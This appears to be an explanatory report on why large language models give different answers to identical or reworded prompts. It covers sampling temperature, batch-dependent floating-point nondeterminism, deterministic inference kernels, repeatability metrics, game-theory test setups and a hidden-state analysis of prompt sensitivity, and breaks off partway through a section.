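# Prompt sensitivity and answer variability in large language models, and how to measure the consistency of their choices

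## What can vary when a language model answers

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and companies and researchers also use them to answer exam questions, grade other models' work and stand in for people in economic experiments. A model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. Rewording the question or reordering the options may change the answer more. Researchers call this second effect prompt sensitivity (a prompt is the text the model receives). Both effects make it harder to say what a model would choose, since it might have answered differently on another try or with another wording. Much of the evidence comes from simple games, because an experimenter can rewrite a game's description without changing the payoffs.

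### From scores to a move

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step a neural network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Noble, in *What is LLM temperature?*, describes how a function called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. The software draws the next token from those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network computes new logits for the longer text. A setting called temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax step:

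pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. Suppose the logits for Rock, Paper and Scissors are 2, 1 and 0, and every other token is negligible. At a temperature T of 1, the model picks Rock about 67 per cent of the time, Paper 24 and Scissors 9. At 0.5, Rock's share rises to 87 per cent, and at 2 it falls to 51, but the ranking stays the same. As T approaches zero, the probability of Rock approaches 1. The formula is undefined at exactly zero, so software set to that temperature always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Even then, identical output is not guaranteed, as Real Python notes, partly because of how the hardware does its arithmetic.

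Users cannot choose greedy decoding on some current models. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists the permitted temperature as 1.0 or unset, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit the setting. To find out how often such a model gives each answer, a researcher has to ask it the same question many times and count the responses.

The scores come from training, which consists mostly of predicting the next word of existing text, and this affects which answers score highly. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher, a deterministic task with one right answer. GPT-4 got 51 per cent right when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the experiment is a useful warning that a token's probability can reflect how common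 a text is as well as whether it is correct.

Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, ran the same models both ways. With reasoning off, the model answers with a single token, and one softmax gives the chance of each move. With reasoning on, the chance of a move is a sum over everything the model might have written on the way to it:

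P(move) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(move | reasoning)

A different token early in an answer can lead to a different argument and a different move. Lowering the temperature makes the likelier tokens even more likely at each step, but there is no simple rule for how that affects the moves.

Models reply in text, and a program has to extract the choice from it. Foster had models with reasoning on end with the sentence "Therefore, I choose X", so the program had only one place to look. A worked example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* trims the spaces from a one-letter answer and raises an error unless the letter is A, B or C. Replies that fail such a check drop out of the count, and there can be many of them. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked for replies in JSON, a data format, and excluded models that complied less than 80 per cent of the time. One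 of these, Gemini 3 Pro, gave usable replies on 1 scenario out of 14. Published choice rates therefore describe only the replies that a program could read. If one wording produces more unreadable replies than another, part of an apparent change in choice may come from the extraction step.

### Two kinds of prompt, and the model's memory

In a game, the model receives a system prompt with standing instructions before play begins, then a next-move prompt each round with the state of play and a request for a move. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) used both to have six models play rock-paper-scissors. Their system prompt described a match against a computer algorithm, listed which move beats which, and ranked a win above a tie and a tie above a loss. In their sample feedback, the model has played Paper against Scissors and lost, and trails by 3 points to 1. The model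 must then choose Rock, Paper or Scissors, giving its reason on one line and its choice on the next. A model might choose Rock and give as its reason that the opponent could well play Scissors again. The program would then read the choice, work out the result and include it in the next message.

System prompts can contain more than rules. For example, one in *String Seed of Thought* (2025) tells the model to write a random string and use it to pick its move, explaining that opponents will exploit predictable patterns.

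The model usually keeps nothing between rounds. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's interface works the same way by default, so the program resends the whole conversation each time. In round six, the model's only record of round five is what that text includes. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares this text, the context window, to a working memory. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers so that the program doesn't have to resend it, but OpenAI still counts the earlier text as input and charges for it.

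Users of Anthropic's interface may write the model's earlier turns, so a researcher can supply twenty rounds of a game that nobody played and look at the model's twenty-first move. According to Anthropic, the newer model Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a program alters earlier messages and then sends back reasoning that the model wrote after them. A researcher who edits a history therefore has to leave that reasoning out.

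### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or defect. Zheng and colleagues used these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 65, 65 | 10, 100 |
| Defect | 100, 10 | 35, 35 |

Defecting scores higher whether the other player cooperates (100 points against 65) or defects (35 against 10), so two players who each maximize their own points get 35 each instead of 65. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) used smaller numbers: 5 for defecting alone, 3 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for cooperating alone.

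Repeating the game can make cooperation a good choice, but not if both players know which round is last, because the argument for defecting in that round then extends back to every earlier one. If instead each round leads to another with probability δ, a player can cooperate until the other defects and then defect in every later round. Against such a player, always cooperating has an expected payoff of 65/(1 − δ), and always defecting has an expected payoff of 100 + 35δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good when δ is 35/65 (about 0.54) or higher. Zheng and colleagues set δ at 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so only the 0.75 treatment is above this threshold.

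Matching pennies has no equilibrium in fixed moves. One player wins by matching and the other by mismatching, so whatever pair of moves they settle on, one of them would rather switch. The equilibrium consists of mixed strategies, which are plans to choose at random with set probabilities. Foster used a lopsided version that the economists Goeree and Holt had tried on people in 2001. In multiples of a base prize, with Row's first and k equal to 2, 4 or 8, it looks like this:

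| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right. These are equal only when p is one half. At any other value, Column would have a single best move, which Row could anticipate. The same calculation with Row's payoffs gives a probability of 1/k that Column plays Left. A bigger prize for Row on Top should therefore change only Column's play. People do not behave this way. Foster reports that when k was 8, 96 per cent of Goeree and Holt's subjects chose Top.

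In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Zheng and colleagues changed the payoffs to 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser when rock beats scissors, and to 3 and 1 for the other wins. This moves the equilibrium to a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors, so an even spread of moves no longer matches equilibrium play. But their sample system prompt does not list the payoffs, so a player could learn them only from the feedback. An even spread in the early rounds is therefore hardly an error.

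### Three comparisons

With a fixed prompt and fixed settings, a model has some probability of picking each option. These probabilities make up its choice distribution. A run is one complete query, started fresh, that gives one draw from that distribution.

Sending the same prompt again measures run-to-run variability. The input is identical, so any difference between the answers comes from the random sampling of tokens or from the hardware or software that computes the token scores.

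To measure prompt sensitivity, researchers replace the original prompt with an equivalent one. A reworded question is equivalent if it keeps the same correct answer and the information needed to reach it, and a redescribed game is equivalent if it keeps the same players, options and payoffs. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes in how a specification is presented to the model from changes to the simulated system itself. By this standard, a record of past moves presented as a table is equivalent to the same record told as a story, but a record with fewer rounds is a different input. The system prompt with the random string is also not equivalent to one that only lists the rules, because it adds advice on how to play.

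History dependence is any change in the probabilities of a model's next move caused by the record of earlier moves and outcomes. We can measure it by changing that record while keeping the instructions fixed.

Tests of whether wording or history affects a model's answers need many runs under each condition. If a model plays Rock 60 per cent of the time and Paper 40 per cent under both of two wordings, a single answer to one wording will differ from a single answer to the other 48 per cent of the time, even though the wording has no effect. Foster collected 40 replies from each open-weight model for each of 12 variants of a decision, every reply in a fresh conversation. When the true probability is one half, the margin of error is still about 4.5 percentage points for the combined 480 replies, and nine points for the commercial models, with 120 replies. Averages over variants can also mislead,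 because a model that always picks the first-listed option will show an even split if the experimenter lists each option first equally often.

In a game of several rounds, the effects of wording and history are mixed. If a new wording changes the model's first move, it also changes the history the model sees in round two, and possibly how the opponent plays. A difference in cooperation over ten rounds therefore reflects both effects. To separate them, an experimenter can give the model the same invented history under both wordings and compare its next move.

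### When a different answer is a fault

Elkins and Chun argue that different replies to two paraphrases are no evidence of failure if readers could fairly interpret the paraphrases differently. They looked for pairs of statements with an exact logical relation and settled on negation. Their example pairs the statement that a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment with the statement that it should not. A model that agrees with the first has to disagree with the second, but it can reject both without contradiction if it holds that the hospital may override the refusal but need not do so. This position could in principle have justified some of the reversals that Elkins and Chun recorded, but human coders found it stated explicitly in only 1 of 198 replies.

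Payoffs also provide a standard for correct answers, but it depends on what the player wants. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defection is the right answer only for a player who wants the points, and Foster's prompt lists the earnings without instructing the model to maximise them. A model that cooperates out of something like concern for the other player has not made an arithmetic mistake. Stability is a weaker requirement that assumes no particular goal. Whatever the model's choices favour, rewriting the prompt without changing the game should not change the distribution of those choices.

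A good player of matching pennies chooses heads and tails with equal probability, so two runs should disagree half the time. The probabilities should not shift when only the letters naming the options change. But a different history of play can justify a shift. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a good player will choose Paper more often against an opponent who has played Rock in nine of ten rounds.

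### Consistency, accuracy and determinism

In this report, a model is consistent if its choice distribution stays the same when an equivalent prompt replaces the original. It is accurate if its answers are right, and deterministic if the same input always gives the same output.

Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, gave six models 300 small arithmetic comparisons, each with the answer "more", "less" or "equal". "More" was correct in 87 of them, so a model that always answered "more", in every wording and on every run, would be perfectly consistent but right only 29 per cent of the time. At temperature zero and with neutral wording, the small model Qwen2.5-3B came close to this, answering "more" in 93 per cent of the cases where that was wrong. The much larger Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 26 per cent. Repeating the questions would have revealed little of this bias,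 because answers barely vary at temperature zero.

A model that answers deterministically can still be inconsistent across wordings. Elkins and Chun reran part of their experiment at temperature zero, and the sensitivity to framing did not fall. Temperature zero can also distort the measurement, because it can exaggerate or hide the effect of a change in wording. Suppose that a model answers with a single token and assigns cooperation a probability of 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under another. At temperature zero its answer reverses, although the two distributions are almost the same. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.55, the model would cooperate under both wordings, and its answers would not show the large change in the odds.

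In rock-paper-scissors, a good player has a stable choice distribution but unpredictable moves. A program that always plays Rock is deterministic and perfectly consistent, but an opponent who notices will win every round. A player who chooses each move at random with probability one third produces a new sequence on every run, and no opponent can do better than break even on average. Language models mostly fail to play this way without an outside source of random numbers. Detecting the failure requires estimating the probabilities from many runs, because whether two particular moves match reveals almost nothing.

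## Why an identical prompt gives different answers

Much of the variation between identical runs is deliberate, because at any temperature above zero the software draws each token at random. The random numbers come from a generator that turns a starting value, the seed, into a fixed sequence. If a researcher could fix the seed and the model computed exactly the same logits each time, every run would produce the same text, even at a high temperature.

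According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), most current serving software (the programs that run a model and handle users' requests) uses random numbers to pick each token. The software generates a random number for every token in the vocabulary, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to that token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. At temperature zero the random numbers have no effect, which leaves greedy decoding. With a fixed seed, only a change in the logits can change the pick. Karvonen and colleagues had one system generate text and a second system recompute each pick from the same seed and the same preceding text. The two agreed on over 98 per cent of tokens. The remaining disagreements came from small differences in the logits, which lowering the temperature does not remove.

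### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three. It adds 4 to 1,230, gets 1,234 and stores 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which it stores as 1,240. The total therefore depends on the order of addition.

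*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a more extreme example. A short program adds four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The sum should always be zero, but the program gets 102 different totals, all tiny. Language models often run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so their rounding errors are much larger.

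Computing one set of logits involves many such sums, often with thousands of terms. A graphics processor (GPU) speeds up a long sum by splitting it into parts, adding up the parts on separate cores and then combining the results. The small GPU programs that do this arithmetic, called kernels, almost always combine the parts in a fixed order when a model is generating text. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a common explanation for varying answers, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, is therefore mostly wrong for language models. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got the same bits every time. However, the number of parts can change from one request to the next.

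### Other people's requests

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, because a GPU working on a single request would be partly idle. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums, but when it is small, a kernel may split each sum among several cores to keep them all busy. Batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, so the additions for the same prompt can happen in a different order at a quiet time than at a busy one. The server would return the same output given the same batch, but a user cannot see or choose the other requests in it.

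Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, show this dependence in a piece of kernel code that uses the batch size to calculate the number of splits. They also examined 83 published kernels written by AI agents for which batching was relevant. In 19 of them, changing the batch changed the output for the same input. The usual kernel tests may miss this because they check whether the result is close enough to a reference and how fast the kernel runs.

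Mixture-of-experts models may add another dependence on the batch. Their layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If the software limits how many tokens an expert can accept, requests in the same batch compete for places, so one user's text can affect which experts process another's. This would change the calculation itself, whereas batch size alone changes only its rounding. Karvonen and colleagues list this effect among the known sources of variation but did not measure it separately.

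### Different chips and changed models

GPU types differ in how they split sums and in how their circuits round. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters under greedy decoding. They ran three small open models on four sets of maths and science problems, using three types of NVIDIA GPU and identical software. Depending on the model and the problem set, between 31 and 100 per cent of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPU types, with a median of about 85 per cent. On a single type of GPU, repeating the run with another seed changed the text in 0 to 25 per cent of comparisons, because the problems fell into different batches. Counting a problem when any two of the three GPU types disagree raises the first figure somewhat, but the gap is far too large for this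 to explain all of it.

Outputs with different text can still give the same final answer. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores changed too, especially for models that write out long reasoning. According to Cooper and colleagues' account of the paper, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems varied by up to 9 per cent, and output length by up to 9,000 tokens, across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size.

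The model behind a name can also change. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stochastic CHAOS* that cloud providers may silently replace a model with a newer version, and note that OpenAI supplies a system fingerprint that lets users track changes to its service. Faults in the serving software can also change the answers. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It systematically kept the most likely tokens from being sampled, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. They also cite a comparison of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference version in how they called tools.

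An update or a bug of this kind shifts the choice distribution for every run made while it lasts. A hundred repetitions run in one afternoon would agree with one another and still differ from a hundred run a month later. If a researcher tests one wording in March and another in April, an update in between could be mistaken for an effect of wording. Alternating the two wordings within the same session avoids this problem.

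Sometimes the prompts are not actually identical. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 writes the current date into the system prompt. When a set of runs continued past midnight, the change of date alone produced differences of up to 37.6 per cent between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed. They held the date constant for all their reported results.

### How a near tie becomes a different text

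Most of these numerical differences are too small to change which token is most probable. Joshi and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an exception. A model is completing the sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", with a probability of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". If the probability of "eggs" falls by 0.001 and that of "butter" rises by 0.001, greedy decoding selects "butter" instead, and the rest of the recipe may change too.

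Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, and let each reply run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and the other differences appeared later in the text.

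Once two answers to the same prompt diverge, they rarely match for long again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) first ran 350 requests one at a time through Llama-3.1-8B to get reference answers of 512 tokens each, then ran the same requests again in changing batches. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most requests had close to zero matching tokens before the next one. The comparison is by position, so one extra word would misalign everything after it even if the meaning stayed the same.

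Whether numerical noise changes the chosen token depends on the gap between the top two logits and on how far the noise moves that gap. Cooper and colleagues measured both. At a typical position the gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, which is too large for rounding error to reverse. But about 1 per cent of positions had a gap below 0.1, meaning that the split in probability between the two tokens was at most 52.5 to 47.5. For small values of x, the share of positions with a gap below x was roughly 0.06x to 0.17x. Changing the GPU type moved the gap by a median of 0.063.

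These figures give a rough idea of why long answers are so fragile. If we take 0.1x as a middle value, about 0.6 per cent of positions have a gap below 0.063. The noise pushes towards the second token only half the time, so the chance of a flip is about p = 0.003 per token. Over L tokens, the chance of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

which is about 0.3 per cent for a one-token answer and about 60 per cent for an answer of 300 tokens. A model that names its move in a single token is therefore much less exposed than one that reasons first. The figure for a one-token answer could still be too low for games, since a choice between two moves is more likely to be a near tie than an average word in a solution to a maths problem.

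The same formula applies to a game of several rounds, with whole replies in place of tokens. If numerical noise alone changed the move in 5 per cent of rounds, independently each time, two runs of a ten-round game would be identical only about 60 per cent of the time. After the first changed move, the two games have different histories.

### Which probabilities move

Comparing only the output text misses changes in probability that are too small to change a token. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured the probabilities themselves. They tested four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training) on three types of NVIDIA GPU and one Huawei chip. The prompts were ten multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection. The researchers ran each prompt in a batch with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other questions and repeated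 each configuration 50 times. They compared runs only up to the first token that differed, so that the preceding text was always the same.

The researchers tracked the ten likeliest tokens at each position over the 50 runs. For about 90 per cent of these tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01 per cent, and for roughly 1 per cent it varied by as much as 5 per cent. These figures understate the variation among tokens with a real chance of being selected, because most of the tracked tokens had almost none. Tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied substantially, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied at all. The pattern was the same for every model and chip, and the variation grew with batch size.

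The softmax function explains the pattern. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts whatever the probability. At a temperature of 1, a small change Δz in one token's logit changes its probability p by approximately

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) Δz

If Δz is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 2.5 percentage points, a probability of 0.2 by 1.6 points, and a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1 points.

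Fu and colleagues conclude that numerical noise probably also has a noticeable effect on text at temperatures above zero. This is plausible for long texts, although they measured probabilities and not the resulting texts. The noise matters less for a single choice between two moves, unless the temperature is zero and the noise shifts a move's probability across 0.5. At higher temperatures, a shift from 0.50 to 0.52 is small compared with the randomness of the draw, and detecting it would take thousands of runs. They tested only small models, each on one GPU, so larger models spread over many GPUs could be noisier.

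### How often answers repeat

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard measures of repeatability at temperature zero in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ask a model every question in a test N times. The total agreement rate for raw text, TARr@N, is the percentage of questions for which all N replies are identical character for character. The rate for parsed answers, TARa@N, is the percentage for which all N replies contain the same answer. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" therefore count as different under TARr@N but the same under TARa@N. Neither rate measures whether the answers are correct.

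Atil and colleagues ran five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. Some of their results, for prompts that included a few worked examples, were as follows:

| Model and task | Same raw text in all 10 runs | Same answer in all 10 runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, navigation | 46% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 0% | 50% | 69% |
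| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college maths | 76% | 89% | 38% |
| Llama-3-70B, college maths | 0% | 25% | 54.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college maths | 0% | 7% | 31.5% |

GPT-4o almost always reached the same answer to the navigation questions, which ask whether a series of steps leads back to the start, though it often worded its reply differently. In college maths, it gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo was far more consistent on the maths questions but far less accurate. Across the experiment, agreement between runs tended to be lower when replies were longer, as one would expect if every extra token is another chance for the runs to diverge. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

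Commercial services hosted all five models, so Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause. But when they ran the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs were identical every time, which is consistent with batching being the cause.

Total agreement is a strict test, and it gets stricter as the number of runs, N, grows. If a model gives its most common answer to a question 95 per cent of the time, the chance that every run produces that answer is 77 per cent for five runs and 60 per cent for ten. Total agreement rates for different values of N are therefore not comparable.

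The models in the table are old, but newer ones also vary between runs at temperature zero. Qwen3-235B, which produced 80 different versions of Feynman's life, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B both date from 2025. Cooper and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B's greedy outputs between runs on the same type of GPU. The text differed in 6 to 20 per cent of comparisons on three problem sets and in none on the fourth. Some models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, do not allow greedy decoding, so repeated runs on them can only measure sampling and numerical noise together.

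Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, tested repetition with sampling switched on. In September 2025 they reported asking open models every question in MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers were the same letter. The percentages of consistent questions for some of the models were:

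| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |

Temperature hardly affected the three larger models, which suggests that they put nearly all the probability on one letter for most questions. Pinhanez and colleagues caution that these models may have seen the test questions in training. The repeated answers were not always right. At a temperature of 0.3, Mixtral consistently gave the same wrong answer on 29 per cent of the questions.

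Overall scores hid how inconsistent the small models were. Llama-3-8B answered barely half of the questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3, yet its accuracy over the ten runs was 59 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. Across thousands of questions, about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A stable benchmark score is therefore no evidence that a model will answer any particular question the same way twice.

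Mixtral-8x7B appears in both tables, with 7 per cent agreement at temperature zero and 99 per cent at 0.3. Several differences between the tests may help explain the gap. College maths is harder than MMLU-Redux as a whole, nine matches out of ten are easier to get than ten, and Atil and colleagues used a commercial host. Reply length probably matters too, because Pinhanez and colleagues cut off most replies after three tokens, just enough for the answer letter, which left the model little room to diverge.

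### Making runs identical, and the cost

Batch-invariant kernels keep the order of addition from changing with the batch by splitting and combining each sum in the same way, however many other requests are present. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three operations in the model that involve long sums and repeated the Feynman test, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The model, Qwen3-235B, is a mixture-of-experts model, so competition for experts evidently had no effect on the replies in this set-up.

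LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work in SGLang, a widely used serving program. It reports 50 trials with the small model Qwen3-8B under varying batches. One prompt produced as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode, but every prompt produced only one in deterministic mode.

Fixed-order kernels are slower because they don't split work in the way that keeps a GPU busy. On a job of 1,000 short texts, Thinking Machines Lab's improved version took 42 seconds, 62 per cent longer than the 26 seconds the ordinary software took. LMSYS reduced the average increase in running time to 34 per cent.

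Gond and colleagues report a higher loss in throughput, 56 per cent, when only one request in a batch needs a deterministic answer. With 11 requests running together in SGLang's normal mode, they measured 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to about 415. In larger jobs where every request ran in deterministic mode, the loss was between 24 and 36 per cent, so a researcher running a whole experiment in that mode should expect a loss closer to this range.

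LLM-42 avoids most of this slowdown by checking tokens after generating them. It generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. If a token doesn't match, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from the corrected text. Mismatches are rare, so more than half of the requests needed no correction. When one of 11 requests required deterministic output, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

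Neither approach guarantees the same output on a different type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues address this by also doing the arithmetic of the main matrix multiplications in a 32-bit format and in a fixed order. With their method, the text differed between GPU types on one problem across the twelve combinations of model and problem set.

Joshi and colleagues argue against making a language model give one fixed output per prompt. A model defines a probability distribution over answers, and they argue that reducing it to a single output hides what a user most needs to know. A model that gives a dangerous reply once in 200 attempts would look safe in a single greedy run. They distinguish bitwise determinism (every run gives the same text) from distributional reproducibility (the frequencies of different answers stay the same) and semantic stability (the meaning stays the same), and think developers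 should aim for the last two.

This is a strong argument against testing a model with one greedy answer per prompt, but a much weaker one against batch-invariant kernels, because they remove the numerical noise without changing the sampling. LMSYS's software accepts a seed with each request, and in deterministic mode the same prompt and seed always give the same text, even at a temperature of 1. A researcher can run one prompt with 1,000 different seeds, count how often each move appears to estimate the choice distribution, and publish the seeds so that someone with the same model, software and type of GPU can reproduce all 1,000 answers.

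## Why prompts with the same meaning get different answers

A reworded prompt gives the network different tokens to process, so it computes different logits. As with numerical noise, the effect on the answer is largest when the options are nearly tied. If a model chooses between two moves with a single token, and every other token is negligible, the softmax formula reduces to

P(first move) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

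Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, a model's logit for cooperating is 0.2 higher than its logit for defecting. At a temperature of 1, the model cooperates 55 per cent of the time. If a rewording shifts the gap by 0.5, so that the logit for defecting is 0.3 higher, the model cooperates 43 per cent of the time. Under greedy decoding, the same rewording switches the model from always cooperating to always defecting.

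If the gap starts at 4, the same shift only lowers cooperation from 98.2 to 97.1 per cent, and the greedy answer stays the same. In both cases the rewording cuts the odds of cooperating by 39 per cent. A model can therefore look insensitive to wording on easy questions because its gaps there are large.

### From hidden states to a bound

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) try to explain mathematically why rewording a prompt shifts the logits. Each layer of a language model turns every token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The last token's hidden state in the final layer determines the logits for the next token. We can treat everything after any given layer as a function that maps a hidden state to the log probability of a particular answer.

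Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at the cut, and let y be the correct answer. The gradient g lists how fast the log probability of y changes as each number in h₀ changes. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the function as a straight line near h₀, which gives

log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The product on the right can't be larger than the length of g times the distance between the two states (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). So, as far as the approximation holds,

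|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the right-hand side were close to zero, the model would have to assign the correct answer almost the same probability under both prompts. Liu and Chu measured both factors at every layer of 11 open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice collections and put them into 12 templates. A template is the fixed text around a question. One adds only the word "Answer:" after the options, and another opens by telling the model that it is a very helpful AI assistant.

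In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, and the bound tended to rise across the layers of every model. Liu and Chu contrast this with ResNet, an image classifier, whose layers mostly bring pictures of the same category closer together. They conclude that language models move equivalent prompts further apart, which leaves the bound too loose to guarantee that the answers agree.

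Liu and Chu also compared types of rewording. Typing errors usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by formatting slips such as extra spaces and stray capitals, and then by synonyms. They attribute this to the way a typing error breaks a word into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. Moving the answering instructions from the end of the prompt to the beginning had a larger effect than adding or dropping a word or two.

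### Problems with the bound

The difference in probability can be small even when the bound is large. Suppose the gradient has a length of 0.05 and the states are 70 apart. The bound is then 3.5, enough for one prompt to make the answer 33 times as likely as the other does. But if the difference between the states is at right angles to the gradient, the approximation predicts no change. Llama3.2-3B's hidden states have about 3,000 dimensions, and in a space that large two random directions are nearly at right angles. A difference of the same length in a random direction would typically change the log probability by only about 0.06.

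When Liu and Chu tracked a random digit instead of an answer letter, the bound was higher, but the actual difference in log probability between prompts was much lower.

The Taylor expansion is also doubtful, because a linear approximation is good only over short distances. Liu and Chu justify it by arguing that prompts with the same meaning have nearby hidden states, but their main finding is that these states move far apart. They acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors. Since the inequality applies only to the approximation, the true difference could exceed the bound.

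Another problem with the ResNet comparison is that Liu and Chu scaled ResNet's vectors to a length of 1, so no distance could exceed 2, but don't appear to have done the same for the language models. Hidden states commonly get longer from layer to layer, and this alone would increase the distances between them. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) instead fitted mathematical transformations from the hidden states under one prompt to those under another, using LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that handles images and text. It then tested whether a transformation fitted with a paraphrase also worked for the original wording. The transformations worked better in later layers, while earlier layers depended more on the exact words. Later layers may therefore share more structure across paraphrases even if the raw distances grow.

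To support the bound, Liu and Chu report that it rises with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of sensitivity, within each model series. But each series has only two or three models, and none of the 11 models has more than about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial chatbots.

Liu and Chu also found that the template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did, in every model except the two smallest GPT-2s. However, a template that raises the logits of A, B, C and D equally doesn't change which letter the model picks. Such shifts are likely in this experiment because some templates end with "Answer:" or ask for a letter, while others stop after the last option, where the next token could as easily be a line break or the start of a sentence.

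### Swapping one hidden state for another

Liu and Chu's best evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on the Taylor expansion or the bound. They ran one prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with the one a second, equivalent prompt had produced at that layer, and then ran the remaining layers. This made the distance between the two hidden states at that layer zero. They then compared the log probability of the correct answer with the one from an ordinary run of the second prompt.

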